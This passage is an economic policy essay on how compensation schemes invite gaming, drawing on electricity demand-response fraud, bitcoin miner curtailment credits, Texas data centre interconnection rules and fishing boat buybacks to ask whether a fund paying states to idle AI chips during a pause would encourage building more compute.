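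Customers can inflate some baselines in hours rather than days. PJM, a grid operator whose territory includes Baltimore, offered a "same day" method that compared a customer's load during an emergency with its load in the surrounding hours. Customers could get two hours' notice, enough time to switch things on. Enerwise, a firm that managed demand response for others, had signed up the state agency that owns Baltimore's baseball and football stadiums. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise, the agency's staff testified that the firm told them to turn on everything they could before an event. For a test in August 2009, they turned on the stadium lights and ventilation, then shut them off 15 minutes before it began.

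On 24 September 2010, people in Baltimore told PJM that the lights were on at the baseball park, although the Orioles had no game there. PJM refused to let Enerwise use the same-day method for that year's three emergencies, so leaving the lights on earned nothing. Measured by a different method, the stadiums had still cut their electricity use by as much as they had promised.

Enerwise had also claimed capacity that it could not reliably deliver. For 2009 it registered the stadiums for a 4.6-megawatt reduction, of which 1.8 megawatts depended on a second backup generator. That generator could not reliably run at the same time as the first, and Enerwise knew that no one had repaired it. PJM's rules let Enerwise choose its test date. On that day, an Enerwise engineer bypassed the sensor that would have shut the generators down, both generators ran for the hour, and he then restored the sensor.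 No one at the stadiums knew how to bypass it, so the second generator would not have been available in a real emergency. An unannounced test would probably have exposed the problem.

FERC fined Enerwise $780,000, about 38 times the $20,726 in profit it had to give back. Enerwise also agreed to spend $500,000 on better meters and automatic controls for its customers.

In other cases the reduction belonged to someone else. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that Ketchup Caddy had registered electricity users with MISO without their knowledge or consent. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and give up about $410 million in profits. The company had spent a decade selling energy savings it had no contractual authority over, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Issues Landmark Enforcement Order in American Efficient* (2026). Better meters would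 not have solved this, because the factory or appliance can be real and its consumption accurately measured. The grid operator has to ask the owner who has the right to sell the reduction.

### Riot's income from switching off

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised computers that earn new bitcoin by performing calculations. Their chips cannot train AI models, but the mines are the closest existing example of large computing facilities that earn money by going idle. The best-known example is Riot Platforms, which runs a large mine at Rockdale in Texas. During the heat wave of August 2023, it cut its power use by more than 95 per cent at times of peak demand. The table uses figures from the company's *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023), with bitcoin valued at Riot's average selling price for each month.

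| | July 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin produced | 410 | 333 |
| Value of that bitcoin | $12.4 million | $9.5 million |
| Power credits | $6.0 million | $24.2 million |
| Demand response credits | $1.8 million | $7.4 million |

Riot's August credits came to $31.7 million, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. The Block's *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August* gives a lower figure for the mining revenue, $8.5 million. Riot mined about $2.9 million less bitcoin than in July and received nearly $24 million more in credits.

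CNBC reported that Texas had paid Riot $31.7 million to shut down. *Riot Responds to Recent Inquiries Regarding Its Power Strategy* (Riot Platforms, 2023) called this headline sensational and inaccurate, because most of the money came from reselling electricity. Riot had bought power in advance under long-term contracts. When the market price rose far enough, Riot sold about $24 million worth back to its supplier, TXU, for credit against future bills. If this covered all 84,000 megawatt-hours that Riot released that month, the average price was about $286 per megawatt-hour.

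Resale of this kind avoids the Rumford problem. Riot can sell whatever contracted power it doesn't use, so nobody has to estimate what it would have consumed, and it would not have earned more by running its machines harder the week before.

The other $7 million or so came from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for reserve service. Large users bid for a fee, which Riot likened to an insurance premium, in return for letting ERCOT control their electricity use when the grid is under strain. ERCOT pays the fee whether or not it uses that control. It spent nearly $1 billion on this programme over the period, and Riot received less than 1 per cent.

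### Whether these payments are perverse

Jason Les, Riot's chief executive, said the credits significantly lowered the company's cost of mining bitcoin. Lower costs make new mines more attractive. Riot had 95,904 machines in place at the end of August 2023, up from 46,658 a year earlier, and planned to nearly double its computing capacity by mid-2024. New mines add to the demand for electricity, which helps create the shortages that make the credits valuable. If a mine exists only because of the credits, paying it to switch off in a heat wave only returns the grid to where it would have been without the mine.

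Reserve payments can also encourage a mine to run during hours when mining alone would lose a little money. The mine has to be drawing power to earn them, because a mine that is already off has no load to shed.

ERCOT, however, is trying to get through the hours of highest demand, not to reduce total electricity use. A mine that runs at night and stops on hot afternoons does not get in the way of that, even if it doubles in size. It also buys power all year, which helps to pay for power stations that others can use when it stops. An ordinary data centre of the same size that ran through every heat wave would be a greater burden on the grid.

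It is also unclear how much of Riot's growth the credits caused. The price at which Riot sold its bitcoin rose 31 per cent in the year to August 2023, which would have encouraged expansion anyway. "Perverse" seems the wrong word for the resale income, since Riot was responding to a market price like anyone else with surplus power. The word fits the reserve fees somewhat better, and it would fit both if Texas wanted less mining, because the growth itself would then be the harm.

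### Curtailment as a condition of connection

AI data centres are now asking for far more power than bitcoin miners ever did, and Texas has begun to require some of them to accept cutbacks as a condition of connecting. On 18 June 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies new users of 75 megawatts or more together instead of one at a time. According to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026), the study gives each project a lower limit, which it can draw at any time without having to cut back, and a higher limit, which is the full amount it wants.

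Suppose a developer wants 300 megawatts and the study finds that the grid can reliably deliver only 200. The data centre can still draw up to 300 only if it agrees to follow ERCOT's instructions at all times, including instructions to cut back. The alternative is to build its own generation on site. The data centre gets the larger connection in return for following instructions, so ERCOT does not have to pay it for every megawatt it might have used. Since the instruction is to stay below a set level, ERCOT can check compliance by reading the meter and needs no baseline.

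Developers could still profit by asking for too much, since the study starts from their own estimates of what they want.

### Requests for power that no one will use

By June 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking requests from large users for more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 89 per cent of it for data centres, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). By August the total was 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* quotes Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

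Developers had a different motive from Rumford's, because no one was paying them for each megawatt they requested. A grid connection takes years to arrange, and a site with one is worth much more than a site without. If asking costs little, a developer who needs 100 megawatts may as well ask for 300, or ask for 100 in three places and build in the first to get connected. An applicant with no customers can hope to sell its site to someone who has them. The grid operator then risks planning expensive power lines for data centres that are never built, with other electricity customers bearing the cost.

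In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue, and ERCOT paused Batch Zero. In September it sorted the projects by how firm their commitments were. The National Law Review gives these totals.

| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm enough to assume in the study | 204 | 66.4 |
| To be studied and given a share of capacity | 158 | 127.9 |
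| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The three groups add up to about 497 gigawatts, more than the August total, so the two counts evidently differ in date or method. Some of the excluded projects may be real but have missed a July deadline for proving that they controlled a site and had posted security. Even the first two groups come to 194 gigawatts, more than twice the grid's record demand. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and by late November there was no public sign that it had lifted the pause on connections.

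Deposits are the usual remedy for speculative requests. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, required the commission to set financial commitment standards for large users. The draft rule of March 2026 would have charged them a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. They would also have had to post security of another $50,000 per megawatt before ERCOT would study their request, and would have forfeited about 80 per cent of that security if they reduced or abandoned the project, according to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026). A developer who requested 500 megawatts and then abandoned the project would have lost about $45 million under the draft.

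The $90,000 per megawatt that a developer stood to lose is a small sum for a serious project. If an H100 and its share of the cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, a megawatt supports some 700 chips, which would cost around $22 million at the price given earlier. The sum at risk is about 0.4 per cent of that. An applicant with no financing would have found the money much harder to raise.

Customers objected to the size of the charges in the draft. Utilities objected because the fees and forfeited deposits would have reduced the investment on which they are allowed a return, and so their earnings. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, a customer would have had to run at its contracted peak demand for five years before getting a full refund. This would have penalised a developer that asked for too much power, but it could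 also have penalised one that later found ways to use less.

On 18 September the commission adopted a softer version. It dropped the non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines for starting to use the power (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). Applicants now pay a flat $100,000 for a study (Novaknown, *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid*, 2026). A project can fall two years behind schedule before its utility has to report the capacity as unused. The utility then takes what it is owed from the security and returns the rest.

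A flat charge does nothing to discourage developers from exaggerating the size of their requests, since it comes to $1,333 per megawatt for a 75-megawatt project but only $200 per megawatt for a 500-megawatt one. The remaining security ties up money, but a developer who expects to get it back loses only the use of that money in the meantime.

A standard contract that the commission's staff proposed on 5 November may deter exaggeration better. It would set a minimum bill based on the customer's contracted peak demand and let ERCOT reallocate the customer's capacity in some circumstances. A developer who contracted for 500 megawatts and used 200 could face charges for power it did not need for as long as the contract lasted. The commission was still taking comments on the proposal that month. Because the contract would affect only developers who signed it, a developer could still join the queue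 with an inflated request and withdraw before signing.

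## Fishing boats bought out of overcrowded fisheries

Governments in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia have paid boat owners to leave fisheries that had too many boats. In these buybacks, the owner sells the government a boat, a fishing licence or both. The owner is paid once, and the government usually hopes he will leave for good, whereas an electricity user who is paid to cut back one afternoon can be paid again the next day.

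Fisheries can become overcrowded with boats even when regulators protect the fish. Suppose a regulator lets boats land 10,000 tonnes of cod a year and closes the season once they reach that total. No one has a guaranteed share, so each owner wants a faster boat to catch more before the season closes, and newcomers join as long as fishing is profitable. The fleet catches the same 10,000 tonnes in less time and at greater cost, and a larger fleet is harder to police. Many of the boats have no other use, so their owners keep fishing. Squires, Joseph and Groves note in *Buybacks in fisheries* that buybacks often begin in a crisis and try to help both the fish stocks and the fishermen.

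### Why an expected buyback attracts boats

Owners who expect a buyback may build boats they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a boat costs $500,000, earns $60,000 a year after running costs, and will sell for $100,000 after five years. Ignoring interest, the owner gets back $400,000 and loses $100,000, so he does not build it. If he expects the government to pay $300,000 for it in year five, he gets back $600,000, a profit of $100,000. Even a 50 per cent chance of that sale would let him break even on average. In the inequality from the first section, the buyback raises *R*, the unit's residual value.

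*Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) analyses this effect for a whole fleet. The figures below come from an earlier version of the model, in *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability* (Munro and Sumaila, 2002).

The regulator allows a catch of 10,000 tonnes a year for ever. Fish sells for $1,000 a tonne, and a boat catches one tonne a day at a running cost of $500. Since the season can last 200 days, 50 boats are enough to take the whole catch. Because the total catch is fixed, the fleet makes $5 million a year before the cost of the boats, however many boats it has. A boat costs $500,000, never wears out and has no use elsewhere. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

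If no one expects a buyback, investors compare the price of a boat with its share of all future profits. At 10 per cent interest, $5 million a year for ever, starting now, is worth $55 million today. People keep buying boats until the fleet has cost that much:

boats = $55 million ÷ $500,000 = 110.

Sixty of these boats are surplus, so the industry has wasted $30 million.

In year ten the government unexpectedly announces that it will cut the fleet to 50 boats and admit no more. Each remaining boat will then be worth $1.1 million, a fiftieth of $55 million, so no owner will sell for less. The government buys 60 boats for $66 million. Owners who sell gain $600,000 each, and those who stay gain the same amount on paper. The buyback doesn't recover the $30 million already spent on surplus boats, but it adds no further waste.

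If investors foresee all this, they know from the start that a boat will be worth $1.1 million in year ten, whether they sell it or keep fishing. That is worth about $424,000 today, so a $500,000 boat effectively costs them only $76,000. The fleet's profits up to the buyback are worth $35.7 million today, and investors buy boats until those profits no longer cover the reduced cost:

boats = $35.7 million ÷ $76,000 ≈ 470.

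Munro and Sumaila's published figure is 476, apparently because of a small arithmetic error. The table uses their figure, and the last column shows the number of surplus boats multiplied by the government's price.

| | Boats built | Surplus boats | Money wasted on them | Cost of buying them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buyback | 110 | 60 | $30 million | none |
| Surprise buyback | 110 | 60 | $30 million | $66 million |
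| Expected buyback | 476 | 426 | $213 million | $469 million |

The expected resale is equivalent to an 85 per cent discount on each boat. Munro and Clark's *Fishing Capacity and Resource Management Objectives* gives 77 per cent for the same example, but that figure is the upfront subsidy that would produce the same fleet without a buyback.

A 1998 World Bank study counted buybacks among the few fishing subsidies that help conservation. In the model, buybacks can help conservation only when they are unexpected.

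Munro and Sumaila admit that perfect foresight is an exaggeration. The government's behaviour is at least as unrealistic, because it pays $469 million to rescue a fishery whose profits are worth $55 million. If it instead set aside a fixed $66 million for year ten, that sum would be worth about $25 million at the start, enough to attract 51 boats on top of the original 110. The government could then buy 88 of the 161 boats at about $750,000 each, leaving 73 fishing. A fixed budget keeps the fleet from growing to 476 boats, but investors still spend the whole value of the expected payment on boats that no one needs.

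### Boats that came back

There is more evidence of boats returning after a buyback than of owners building them beforehand. Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999), in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, surveyed programmes around the world and found that most had similar aims but very different designs. Better design could improve results, but they doubted that buybacks alone would do much to conserve fish. Munro and Sumaila cite the survey as evidence that fishing capacity tends to return gradually.

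Between 1995 and 1998 the US government spent $24.4 million on 79 boats that caught cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish off New England, or about $309,000 a boat. These boats had landed about 19 per cent of the catch in 1996 but held less than 5 per cent of the permits, because many permit holders caught little or nothing. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that 62 previously inactive boats had since started fishing. Those boats had more than two-thirds of the capacity the government had bought, measured by length, tonnage and engine power. Nine of the 54 sellers GAO interviewed had used the money to buy another boat and return to the fishery.

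Catches rebounded much less than capacity did. In 1998 the newly active boats and the returning sellers replaced only about 15 per cent of the catch that the buyback had removed, so the buyback had reduced the catch, at least for a while. But regulators were also limiting fishing days and closing fishing grounds, which may have held the new boats back. The number of permits with catches above 1,000 pounds fell only from 871 in 1996 to 849 in 1999. Another 796 permits had smaller catches or none, and their holders could still start fishing more.

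### Paying for licences that no one was using

A government can try to buy unused licences before their owners start fishing, as New England did in a separate permit buyback. This does not reduce the current catch, because these owners are not fishing. It protects against their starting later, which may be worth paying for, but an owner who gives up only the chance to fish should accept a low price.

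Governments can also buy idle capacity by mistake. In *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, the economists Theodore Groves and Dale Squires warn that when a programme pays by a boat's size or engine power and takes the lowest bids, the least active owners are likely to win. Suppose the owner of a busy 100-tonne boat wants $400,000, while eight owners of 100-tonne boats that have not left harbour for three years will accept $50,000 each. For $400,000, the government can remove either 100 tonnes of working capacity or 800 tonnes of idle capacity. If officials choose by tonnes removed, they will buy the idle boats, and the fleet will catch as much as before.

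New England's boat buyback guarded against this by requiring owners to show that they had earned at least 65 per cent of their fishing revenue from these species in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994, before the programme began.

Washington State spent about $14 million on 827 salmon licences between 1995 and 1998, but bought no boats (Muse, 1999, *Washington State Commercial Salmon Fishery Buyback Programs, 1995-1998*). The number of licences fell from 2,476 in 1994 to 1,530 in 1998, but the number that landed no salmon rose from 485 to 892 as catches shrank and prices weakened. More than half of the remaining licences were unused, and GAO warned that their owners might return if salmon fishing recovered. Meanwhile, 229 of the sellers were still fishing in Oregon or Alaska, and those in Alaska had more than tripled their catch of fish other than salmon.

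A buyback may pay for an active boat that would soon have stopped fishing anyway. In several programmes, according to Groves and Squires, the boats sold were often old and in poor repair, and many of their owners were close to retirement. The government paid them to leave slightly sooner than they otherwise would have, so much of the reduction lacked additionality. Public money can also replace private money. Norwegian boat owners reportedly had a preliminary plan to finance a buyback themselves but shelved it when they learned the government was prepared to pay.

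### Closed entry and secure shares of the catch

Buybacks have worked better where no one could replace the boats that were bought and the remaining owners had secure rights to fish. In 1998 Congress ordered the purchase of nine of the 30 factory trawlers, which catch and process fish on board, in the Bering Sea pollock fishery off Alaska. The law required the scrapping of eight, barred the ninth from fishing in American waters, and allowed new factory trawlers only to replace any of the remaining 21. It also encouraged the owners of those 21 to form a cooperative, which divided a fixed allocation of pollock among its members.

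The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* notes that the owners who remain after a buyback can cancel it out by making their boats larger or more powerful. Closing the fishery to new entrants does not prevent this. An owner with a guaranteed share, however, can catch it whenever he likes, so he gains nothing from a bigger boat. In 1999 the cooperative left four more trawlers idle and still caught its full allocation.

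The Bering Sea buyback cost $90.2 million, but $75 million of that was a government loan to pollock fishermen. Such loans should also weaken the incentive to build boats in advance. In the model, a buyback that the remaining owners pay for in full attracts no extra boats, because it only moves money from the owners who stay to those who leave.

In the early 1970s, Norway began licensing its purse seiners, boats that surround shoals of fish with a net, by cargo capacity. It began buybacks in 1979, using government grants to withdraw some licences and combine others on fewer boats. According to *Buy-back programs for fishing vessels in Norway*, the fleet's total capacity then stayed roughly constant for many years while profits per boat rose.

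In 2003, the US government lent Pacific coast trawler owners the money for a buyback, and the owners of the remaining boats repay the loan through fees on their catch. Squires and colleagues say the buyback improved attitudes among the owners and helped prepare the way for individual quotas, which began in 2011 and give each owner a tradable share of the catch.

These cases support the claim that closed entry and secure rights make a buyback last. But GAO's evidence from the Bering Sea covers only one season, and the owners of 21 trawlers can probably agree more easily than hundreds of small operators. The buyback's effect is also hard to separate from that of the rights, since guaranteed shares might have led owners to retire surplus boats without payment.

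People can still build boats before entry closes, and the closure may even encourage them to, because a boat is worth more when newcomers are kept out. In the model, each boat is worth $1.1 million because the government enforces the closure perfectly after year ten. If investors thought newcomers would get in anyway, they would expect a lower price and build fewer boats. The government therefore has to close entry, or set a cut-off date for payments, before investors start to expect a buyback.

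In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues considered replacing closed entry with individual quotas. They concluded that quotas could not be relied on to remove the problem completely, and suggested adding taxes. A tax on the catch, for example, could take back some of what people hope to gain by owning a boat when the government hands out the quotas.

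### Surprise and repetition

A surprise buyback does no extra damage in the model because investors have already decided how many boats to buy. But a government will find it hard to surprise the same people again. British Columbia had a salmon boat buyback in 1972. *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries* (Muse 1999) describes how Canada then spent C$80 million retiring the province's salmon licences under a 1996 plan and began another round in 1998. Anyone who kept a spare licence after the 1996 round had good reason to think the government might buy it in a later one.

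Owners can also learn from buybacks in other fisheries. The US government had funded ten programmes since 1976, and GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (1999) reported that industry groups or Washington State had proposed six more. The sponsors' preliminary cost estimates for five of the six came to between $150 million and $220 million.

According to Munro and Clark, Jorgensen and Jensen argued that fishermen in the European Union and their bankers come to expect repeated buyback schemes and invest accordingly. A lender who expects the government to buy a boat may finance one that it would otherwise refuse. But Jorgensen and Jensen based their conclusion that buybacks were likely to destabilise the fishery on a simulation, not on a count of boats built to sell, so the size of the effect in real fleets remains uncertain.

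Munro and Sumaila expect the small number of boats returning to a fishery to grow sharply once owners anticipate further buybacks. Owners may anticipate even a first programme if governments debate it publicly for years, as they probably would with payments for an AI pause.

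## Whether a pause fund would reward building AI compute

Boat owners who expect a buyback may build boats to sell to it. A state that expects a pause fund could similarly add chips to be paid for idling them. By the test in the first section, adding a chip is profitable when *sT* + *R* > *c*, where *s* is the monthly payment, *T* is the number of months it lasts, *R* is the chip's value afterwards and *c* is its cost.

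The H100 price given earlier, $31,250 before rounding, still looks about right. Sellers were listing single cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a chip-rental company. An H100 rented at $2 an hour earns $1,460 in a 730-hour month. A fund that replaced this income would cover the chip's price in about 21 months.

Rents are now above $2 an hour. A one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Nebius, which rents out chips without long contracts, raised its price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's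 *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

The chip also needs a building, cooling and a power connection. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of data centre projects and finds that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of their capital cost. If its share is two-thirds, a $31,250 chip requires another $15,625 of construction, so *c* is $46,875. The table shows how long a fund paying each rent in full would take to cover these costs.

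| Hourly rent | Monthly payment | Months to repay the chip | Months to repay chip and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (contract, October 2025) | $1,241 | 25 | 38 |
| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | $1,716 | 18 | 27 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $2,000 | 16 | 23 |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $2,577 | 12 | 18 |
| $4.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | $3,285 | 10 | 14 |

The last two rows overstate what owners earn, because chips rented by the hour go unrented some of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre's chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, so an advertised rate of $3.53 an hour would bring in an average of only $2.47 for each hour of the month. A fund that paid $3.53 for every hour would therefore pay owners more to switch their chips off than they earned by renting them out. Electricity makes less difference, because an H100 and its cooling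 use only about $80 worth a month at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and deducting this from the $2,000 payment delays repayment by only a month.

The fund would have to pay less than $781 a month, or 39 per cent of the October transaction rate, to avoid repaying the full $46,875 over a five-year pause. For a ten-year pause, the limit is $391 a month. Both limits assume that the chip is worthless when the payments end, and any remaining value would lower them.

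### Falling rents and old chips

Rents usually fall as a chip ages and better ones come out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model this decline and assume that owners replace their chips every four years. If the fund's rate began at $2,000 a month and fell by a quarter each year, the payments would cover the cost of the chip and its share of the building in 28 months, compared with 23 at a constant rate. If the rate halved each year, repayment would take five and a half years.

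A fund's payments might not follow the decline in rental prices. If a pause stopped people renting out chips, there would be no market price to consult, so officials might keep paying the rate from the day the pause began. Over ten years, a fixed $2,000 a month comes to $240,000 a chip, whereas a rate that started there and fell by a quarter each year would come to about $91,000. Unlike the market, the fixed rate would protect owners from obsolescence.

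Lately, though, old chips have held their value. Most people in the market expected H100 rents to drop once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, but SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January 2026 and that even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The firm invests in AI, but its H100 figure fits the other evidence, since contract rates were rising past $2 an hour in late January and the October index was $2.74.

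A pause fund could make old chips even more attractive. Owners normally retire a chip when it earns too little to cover its electricity and data centre space. A switched-off chip uses almost no electricity and could be stored in a warehouse, so owners could earn money from it again if the fund counted it. An A100 has about 0.32 times the capacity of an H100. If the fund paid $2,000 a month per H100-equivalent, an A100 would earn about $630 a month, and a buyer who paid a hypothetical $5,000 for it would recover that in eight months. If the fund instead paid the same amount for every chip, the A100 would earn as much as an H100, and the buyer would recover the price in less than three months.

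The cost of chips also varies between countries. In September 2026 a seller in China quoted 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, while the highest rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At that rent, recovering the purchase price would take 40 months. SMM cautioned that one quote does not represent the market. If prices differ this much between countries, a single worldwide payment would give the strongest incentive to the states that can buy most cheaply.

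### Full compensation as free insurance

A fund could cause overinvestment even if no one bought a chip solely for the payments. Suppose a company is considering spending $100 million on a data centre that would earn $130 million after running costs, ignoring interest. There is a 40 per cent chance that governments will agree a pause just after it opens, in which case it would earn nothing. Its expected income is 60 per cent of $130 million, or $78 million, so the company should not build.

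If a fund promises to replace all the lost income, the company receives $130 million whether or not the pause happens, so it builds. On average, $22 million of the investment goes to waste. Even partial compensation could change the decision, because any payment above $55 million, or 42 per cent of the lost income, would make the project profitable on average.

In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro analysed the same problem for land that a government might take for public use. An owner who expects to be paid the full market value of whatever stands on the land has no reason to consider that the government may demolish it, so he builds too much. In their model, the government can avoid this by paying nothing or by paying a fixed sum that does not depend on what the owner has built. Compensation can still be useful if officials care only about costs in their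 budget, because they may take too much land if it is free. That argument is weaker when an international fund pays, since the government that orders the shutdown may not bear the cost.

AI companies already have some reason to prepare for a pause by ordering fewer chips or negotiating the right to cancel orders. A credible promise of full compensation would weaken that incentive just as a pause became more likely.

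A pause fund could also encourage companies to rush to install chips before a pause begins. A 100-megawatt data centre full of Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at current prices, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so a year's shutdown would cost its owner up to $2.4 billion in revenue. They estimate that opening such a centre a year late would cost only $543 million, partly because the company can also delay buying the chips. A fund that covered lost revenue would therefore pay the owner of a finished centre over four times what a year's delay would cost the owner of an unfinished one.

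### How chips differ from HFC-23

These incentives resemble those of the refrigerant factories, but a state would find them harder to exploit. A factory could make more waste gas by adjusting a reactor, whereas a state would have to spend $46,875 on each new chip and its share of the building. At $2,000 a month, five years of payments would return about two and a half times that sum. This is a good investment, but the state would be risking far more of its own money than a factory did, and the treaty might never happen.

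The extra HFC-23 was gone once a factory had burned it, and the damage came from the credits, which allowed buyers to emit more elsewhere. A pause fund need not permit anyone to run more AI elsewhere, so an extra chip that stayed off would do no immediate harm. But the chip would still exist, and its owner could collect another payment for it every month. Chips that are off suffer little wear, and if the pause also held back better chips, old ones would not become obsolete either. Their value when the pause ended, *R*, could therefore be substantial. Their durability makes idle chips dangerous, and by raising *R* it also makes them a better investment.

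Countries hosting CDM projects had no cap on their emissions, and making extra waste gas broke no rule. A pause treaty could ban all new capacity, and Scher and colleagues would have members track newly made chips. Buying more chips would then be a violation, though inspectors would have to be able to detect it. This is probably the most important difference from the CDM, but a ban would protect the fund only after it took effect. States could still buy chips freely during the years of negotiation beforehand. A limit set too high would also do little to protect the fund, as Russia's surplus emission allowances showed under Joint Implementation.

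Refrigerant companies wanted money, but states also want computing power for their armed forces and intelligence services. A state that thought its security depended on AI might turn down any plausible payment. Another might accept the money and treat its idle chips as a strategic reserve paid for by other countries.

### North Korea's reactor freeze

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear site at Yongbyon. It would stop a small working reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and halt construction of two larger reactors. In return it would get two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. Until the first was ready, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year to make up for the energy it was giving up. Most of that energy was planned output from the two larger reactors, which had never generated any power.

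Defenders of the agreement argue that the oil was a cheap way to gain time. Yongbyon made no new plutonium for eight years while inspectors watched the site, and North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have supplied material for many more bombs.

Critics say the United States rewarded a threat and left North Korea able to carry it out. The small reactor survived, as did about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another way to make a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor within months and extracted plutonium from the rods. It tested a bomb in 2006 and the next year accepted more oil for shutting down the same reactor.

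Both accounts can be right, because the freeze delayed the programme and also preserved much of it. The episode is poor evidence that payments cause states to build, since North Korea had started building the reactors years before anyone offered it oil. It does show that a state can be paid twice for the same shutdown if it keeps the equipment. Chips would probably be easier to restart than a reactor, and their owner could move them.

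### Whether buyers need any encouragement

The obvious objection is that buyers already want AI chips without payments from a fund. The largest American technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. SemiAnalysis reported that spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When it asked providers for as few as 64 older chips, half had none left. Factories were also short of advanced processors and memory.

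When manufacturers are selling everything they can make, another buyer mostly raises the price and takes chips from someone else, so the world's total supply of chips hardly changes that year. A data centre also takes about two years to open in the United States, so a state that reacted late could not get new capacity running in time. In these conditions, most of the fund's money would go to owners who would have bought their chips anyway, which would be wasteful but would not cause much extra building.

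This is a good argument for the next year or two, but over a longer period, higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. SemiAnalysis describes rental companies rushing to secure hardware before prices rise, which pushes prices up further, and buyers hoping for pause payments would add to the rush. Even if the fund did not change the number of chips, it could change who owns them. A government with few paying customers for AI might outbid a cloud company because it expected the payments, which would leave more states with enough compute to break out of the pause.

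The objection also assumes that people can still make money by running the chips. If a pause bans their use, commercial buyers will leave the market, and companies will have chips that they can neither run nor rent out. Suppose the price of an H100 then falls to $5,000. A fund that still pays $2,000 a month for newly bought chips will repay a buyer in less than three months, and its payments may be the main return left from owning one. The incentive to buy could therefore be weakest during a boom and strongest just after the pause begins. (A buyer who expected the pause to end soon would have another reason to buy at that price.)

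The incentive to build compute would depend heavily on what the pause allowed. If companies could keep serving customers with existing models, chips would stay in demand and the fund would have less income to replace. A complete shutdown would create the largest claims for compensation and the greatest danger that people would buy chips in order to claim it.

### How a larger stock shortens the warning time

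The harm from extra chips goes beyond the money spent on them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines two rival countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than six months because most of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of those remain as the gap closes.

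In the model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles once a year. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but a follower that breaks out later closes it faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower breaks out at month 12, and 5.7 months if it breaks out at month 24.

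The leader therefore has less time to discover a breakout and respond. Gan calculates how much inspection would deter one, using invented payoffs for each country:

- 2.5 if both keep to the pause, before paying for inspections
- 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race

A country that breaks out of the pause gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes too. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, the average is 2.5, the same as for keeping to the pause, so inspectors need at least that chance of discovering a breakout before the follower catches up. As the catch-up time shrinks, they have to work faster.

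| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to discovery that deters a breakout | Cost of inspection to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

(The average time to discovery can be longer than the catch-up time because a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter.)

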